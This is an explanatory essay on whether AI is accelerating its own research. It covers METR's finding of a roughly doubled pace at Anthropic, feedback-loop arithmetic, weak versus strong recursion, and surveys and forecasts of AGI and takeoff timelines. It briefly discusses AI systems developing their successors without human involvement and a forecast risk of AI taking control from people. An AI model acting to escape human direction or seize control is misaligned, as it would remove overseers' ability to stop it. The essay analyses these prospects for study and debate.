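She points out that this is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. The agreement depends partly on her assumption that labour supplies half of research effort. If labour supplies a third, as in OpenAI's budget, the second step uses the cube instead of the square, and the range widens to between 8 and 27.

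Her third step explains why doubling the pace once does not keep it doubled. Suppose software used to improve threefold each year while research effort also grew threefold. Doubling that pace means improving ninefold a year, which requires research effort to grow ninefold a year too. New staff and chips still supply a threefold increase, so AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, the pace would gradually sink back to what it was.

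In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if a loop has strength g, each gain leads to a further gain g times as large, then to one g² times as large, and so on. The total is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). As long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by this total, so g would have to be 1/2 to double the pace.

| Strength of the loop | Pace if staff and chips keep growing | Pace if they stop growing |
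|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25× | slows down |
| 0.5 | 2× | slows down |
| 0.67 | 3× | slows down |
| 0.9 | 10× | slows down |
| 1 | keeps speeding up | stays the same |
| Above 1 | keeps speeding up | keeps speeding up |

A doubled pace therefore fits a loop strength of 0.5, which is only halfway to sustaining itself. The September estimate of 0.56 implies a slightly larger increase, of 2.3-fold. METR's result is thus consistent with the finding that the loop was below the threshold. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 fits less well, because it would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. He is right only if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range or AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

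These figures describe the pace once it has settled, but Anthropic's pace had been rising for only a year. The loop may have been stronger than 0.5 if the pace was still rising in October, or weaker if a one-off improvement in training methods caused part of the rise.

The same doubling can also mean different things for different parts of the argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, changed his mind a great deal about how soon AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately about whether an intelligence explosion will follow. He goes through the loop link by link:

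- **From capability to labour.** A modest rise in ECI had recently brought a large increase in useful research labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From labour to total research effort.** Labour alone had roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of chips. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a shortage that starts to matter later.
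- **From research effort back to capability.** Some progress came more easily than expected, for example from reinforcement learning, which suggests slightly better returns.

He adds that a sceptic who accepts that progress sped up, but denies that AI did the extra work, has to conclude that ordinary research was more productive than expected. That strengthens the last link instead of the first. The argument holds if research stays this productive, but fails if reinforcement learning was a single large discovery that companies have now mostly exploited, or if Anthropic's slow baseline accounts for the difference.

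Davidson's view of chips seems right. If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers were 0.5 and the two mattered equally, extra labour alone could at most double research effort. Cotra's arithmetic suggests that software progress had already more than doubled, so an elasticity that low looks doubtful. But Anthropic was adding chips for experiments throughout the year, and METR's public evidence does not show what the extra labour would have achieved without them.

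Software progress may also depend on ever larger training runs, in which case the loop would weaken once training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this concern by suggesting that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept building larger data centres. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

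According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told investors shortly before METR's report that it might soon meet this definition, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. A company can cross this threshold with a feedback loop well below the self-sustaining level of 1. The threshold is still a sensible warning, because a company that waits for proof of a self-sustaining loop may have little time left to act.

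### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks people reacting to METR's report confused two processes, weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is important in making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to produce more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. He accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, on a large and growing scale, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying.

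The evidence from inside the companies supports him on this. People at OpenAI and Anthropic were still choosing the problems, and METR's interviews suggested that AI was assisting people more than working autonomously. This also matters for control, because people who direct each step have a chance to stop.

It is less useful for predicting speed. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on autonomy, so a laboratory whose staff approve every experiment could still meet it if each new model made them productive enough. But autonomy can affect speed, because people can supervise only a limited number of agents. If weak recursion keeps speeding research up, human attention becomes the limiting factor, and a company must then let the pace level off or hand over more of the decisions. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress in the coming year than anyone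 has yet seen.

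## 2016 to November 2026: the odds given by surveys and forecasters

The published odds of a takeoff rest largely on judgement, because nobody can measure a takeoff before it happens. AI researchers, professional forecasters and company founders have given such odds for years. Their estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the questions often differ. One person may doubt that present methods lead to AGI at all, another may expect AGI but not for decades, and a third may expect it soon but think progress will stay gradual afterwards.

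### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The dates below are when the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent probability.

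| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 69 years later, though the last two columns should be nearly the same because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. One likely reason is that AI Impacts asked about particular jobs just before the occupation question, including the one that respondents thought machines would take over last. People who have just pictured a surgeon or a mathematician at work may find full automation harder to imagine than people who have been thinking about "tasks".

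The form of the answer also affected the dates. Respondents who gave the chance of success within a fixed number of years implied later dates than those who named the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance. A single survey date is therefore uncertain by decades, even without any doubts about the respondents' expertise.

Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the respondents learned something or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 forecast was within that range, at 24 years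 ahead.

AI Impacts also asked respondents to rate the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In each survey, slightly more than half rated the argument's chance of being broadly correct as "about even" or better. "About even" covered 41 to 60 per cent, so some of these people thought the argument was probably wrong.

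The researchers surveyed in 2016 were much less confident of a sudden change. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching the high-level standard, and a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological improvement in the same two years. They did not dismiss the takeoff argument, but they thought its fastest version would probably not happen.

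### The 2022 tournament and the quarrel after it

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). One of its questions was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
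| AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered this question, and just five of the experts specialised in AI. The groups disagreed much more about the next few decades than about the century as a whole.

The AI specialists and the superforecasters disagreed far more about danger. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and months of argument did little to close the gap.

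In a follow-up study by the institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, so different timelines don't explain their disagreement.

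When the institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the two groups' answers were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly enough for people to notice problems and respond. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the speed of change, and no event that the two groups could expect to see by 2030 would have brought their views much closer.

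### Whether present methods are enough

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite this result as a forecast that it is far away. A researcher could expect AGI in 2030 and still answer "very unlikely", because companies also look for new approaches while they scale up the old ones. The answer also doesn't indicate how fast a takeoff would be. If only one missing idea separates present systems from AGI, finding it could lead to a sudden jump.

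Since the survey, companies have trained models much more heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Whether that counts as scaling a current approach or adopting a new one is partly a matter of judgment, but it has enabled models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof makes it hard to maintain that a system trained on human work can never go beyond that work. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

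The AAAI majority could still be right about AGI, which requires more than mathematics. The missing abilities might include continued learning on the job and judgement in work where nobody can score the answers quickly. The proof shows that present methods can perform at a very high level in one kind of work, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so in most kinds.

### Dates given in 2026

The largest recent source of dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AGI that the institute asked between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039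 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

The 2050 date is easy to misreport because it leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but the correction is larger than many of the disagreements reported in the news.

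Individual forecasters who follow AI closely mostly give much earlier dates. Scott Alexander published his odds in June in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. In August Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at Redwood Research, gave his in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. After METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, the AI Futures Project revised its dates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought the revision went slightly too far.

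| Forecaster | What has to exist | Odds or date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI that beats 90% of professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every such occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
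| Greenblatt | AI that beats people at every job | Median around 2033 |
| Clark | AI able to create its own successor with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

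Some of these forecasts are compatible. Clark's system only needs to be good at building AI, so it could arrive in 2028 even if the panel's AGI, which must also outperform lawyers and accountants, were still many years away. His 60 per cent forecast also doesn't specify how fast the system will work, so an AI that built its successor unaided, but no faster than people would have, would satisfy it without any takeoff.

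The definition also matters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' predictions. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system that can pass as human in a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from its parts. The median forecast was roughly fifty years away in 2020 and less than ten by the end of 2024. A system could take over all of AI research and still be unable to assemble the car, so the forecast date may come well after a takeoff has begun.

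Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When Patel asked him about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025) quotes the exchange and notes that its own forecasters had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures Project did. A decade is a long timeline by the standards of these forecasters, but it would have been one of the shortest in the 2016 survey.

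Naam objects to how short timelines are calculated. He says influential forecasts imply that in 2027 AI will complete tasks that take humans years, far longer than any task agents complete in practice inside OpenAI and Google. This is a good reason to distrust dates based only on benchmark trends. It matters less for Clark's forecast, because a company could automate its research with agents that divide long projects into short tasks.

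### Odds on the speed afterwards

Subtracting the forecast date of one milestone from that of another can give a misleading estimate of how long a takeoff would last. Greenblatt, for example, expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats people at every job around 2033, a gap of two or three years. But he also says that if he saw the research fully automated, he would probably expect the later milestone within a year.

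These figures are consistent. Two median dates can come from different futures, so the gap between them is not a forecast of the wait between the milestones. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Research automation arrives in 2028 in the first, and the later milestone follows in 2029. The dates are 2031 and 2036 in the second future, and 2033 and 2034 in the third. The median dates for the two milestones are 2031 and 2034, three years apart, but the median wait is one year.

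The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake in reporting its panel's views on speed. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that 23 per cent of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23 per cent, but so would an expert who sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report.

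A smaller survey by METR (2025) and the institute asked about acceleration directly. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the rate of AI progress would triple by 2029, so that three years' worth would fit into one. The experts put it at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 8 per cent. Eighteen people are too few to represent experts or superforecasters in general. Still, METR later found a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic in 2026, which is a considerable step towards an event that both groups thought unlikely within four years.

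METR's finding surprised professional forecasters. The AI Futures Project took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz questioned the surprise, asking what people had expected METR to find given what the companies were already saying.

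In response, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of projecting when AI would replace human researchers. A straight-line projection of research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, gives a date between July and the end of 2027. Projecting how much more Anthropic's staff say they produce gives mid-2028, and projecting the share of research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Finally, they kept only those simulations from their old model in which AI's help had reached 1.7 by November, and the median date in these was February 2027.

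The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them. If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date calls for particular caution because it relies on the model's most extreme simulations. The model gave a probability of less than 4 per cent to something that then happened, so either an unlikely thing occurred or the model is wrong, and selecting those simulations assumes the first. The post lists ways the model may have been wrong and reaches no firm conclusion. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller speed-up in May moves the date later.

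In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). For that to happen, AI has to take over AI research soon and then improve very quickly. If there is a one in two chance that AI takes over the research soon enough, the chance that it then improves fast enough has to be two in three to give his overall figure. Christiano was the leading gradualist in the earlier debate, so his forecast is more striking than the same number would be from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

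Christiano warns against taking such figures too literally. In lectures that month, he described a high risk that AI would take control from people within three years. But he knew of no model or set of comparable cases on which to base a number, and said that any figure "is an expression of someone's subjective opinion" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

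### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have repeatedly expected AI to take longer to pass particular tests than it did. In 2022 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later they still said 2025. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI could do it by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a forecast that proved wrong sooner. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. However, the set contained only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the five-year error came from two more problems.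 The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

The panel did no better on a question that didn't depend on a benchmark. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6 per cent a year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came about a year later. One miss proves little, since events with a 6 per cent chance do happen, but several in the same direction suggest that the panel's dates are too late, at least for abilities that a test or a proof can demonstrate.

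By 2026 the panel's forecasts had started to catch up with AI progress. In spring its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take people about three and a half hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that reliability. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If the 80 per cent time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later reported for its main measure, it would have passed eight hours by the autumn of 2026.

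People with something to announce have made the opposite mistake, predicting progress too early. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, of which only one, a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so the one-in-five success rate doesn't represent AI forecasts in general.

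Another failed forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in early 2025 expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In a February 2026 interview, he said this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who recounts the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026), thinks the prediction was clearly wrong. It was wrong about programmers in general, but someone who had ignored it would have struggled to understand Anthropic a year later. In the same interview, Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would exist within ten years.

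His company, Anthropic, had earlier gone further and predicted extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 per cent. It gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but said more precise ones would have been better.

Outside experts have underestimated how soon AI could solve well-defined problems, while company leaders have expected people to rely on it for ordinary work sooner than they have. A takeoff inside an AI laboratory falls somewhere between these two cases, because much of the research is easy to check but some of it isn't.

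A few forecasters have good records over longer periods. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, his collaborator, judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he got nearly all of it right, but also lists his errors, including a flood of AI propaganda that never came. The AI Futures Project's dates have been less steady. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November, and a year later his group put the odds of comparable AI before 2028 at about half. He had reasons for every change, including mistakes in his own model. Moving a median four years later and then about seven years earlier is honest forecasting, but changes that large mean nobody should plan around a particular year.

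No one has a track record of predicting a takeoff. Forecasters who correctly predicted benchmark scores, revenue or chip prices have shown that they understand how AI develops when people do the research, but that understanding may not carry over to a period in which AI does it.

### Who gives the odds

About 15 per cent of the authors who were sent AI Impacts' 2023 survey replied, so people with strong feelings about AI's future may be overrepresented. The respondents knew machine learning well, but most had never had to forecast anything, and many worked on narrow problems rather than on the largest models. Most of the respondents to AAAI's survey were academics, who rarely have the computing power to test what scaling does. They may also prefer to believe that the field needs new ideas, since producing them is their job.

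Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which makes them less likely to be swayed by excitement but helps less when nothing similar has happened. In 2022 their predicted date for AGI was much later than the experts', but in 2026 it was slightly earlier.

Company leaders see unreleased models and know how much their staff rely on them, but they also raise money by describing what comes next. Hindustan Times published Clark's 60 per cent figure as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. The figure still deserves some weight because Anthropic was at the same time asking for the option to slow or pause AI development, which would be an odd request from a market leader that cared only about its share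 price.

Independent forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project's post argues for an urgent pause, and its authors became known for a story about a rapid takeoff. Sceptics whose reputations rest on such stories being wrong have the opposite interest. Both groups are better judged by whether they have changed their minds when the evidence went against them than by their motives. Lifland moved his dates later when his model turned out to be wrong. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, admitted that AI had advanced much faster than he had expected.

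### Multiplying the three claims

The chance that all three claims in the dispute are true is the chance that present methods reach human-level AI, times the chance that a rapid takeoff follows, times the chance that such a takeoff changes nearly everything. The figures below are invented to illustrate three attitudes.

| | Sceptic | Undecided | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods reach human-level AI within 20 years | 40% | 70% | 95% |
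| If so, a rapid takeoff follows | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| If so, it changes nearly everything within ten years | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| **Chance of a rapid takeoff** | 4% | 17.5% | 57% |
| **Chance of all three** | 2% | 10.5% | 51% |

The undecided person thinks that human-level AI will probably come and that a rapid takeoff probably won't follow. But a 17.5 per cent chance of a takeoff is slightly more than one in six, and few people would dismiss a danger or an opportunity with those odds.

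The third number is as open to dispute as the others. Early in 2026, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public each gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth for the American economy. The experts expected growth of only about 4 per cent even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will go from being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years.

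Human-level AI could also transform the world without a rapid takeoff. For the undecided person, the chance of human-level AI without a rapid takeoff is 52.5 per cent (0.7 × 0.75). If there is a 40 per cent chance that such AI would still change nearly everything over the same period, that adds 21 percentage points to the 10.5 from a takeoff. This person's total chance of a transformed world is then 31.5 per cent, and two thirds of that comes from outcomes without a takeoff.

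The multiplication is easy to misuse. A critic could divide the second claim into ten requirements, such as enough chips, enough data and good enough research taste, give each a seemingly generous 75 per cent chance, and get a product under 6 per cent. But the requirements are not independent, since AI that chooses experiments well needs fewer chips, and a laboratory that lacks one of them may find another way. An enthusiast could make the opposite error by taking the odds of a takeoff from people who already assume that human-level AI is about to arrive, without multiplying by the chance that it does.
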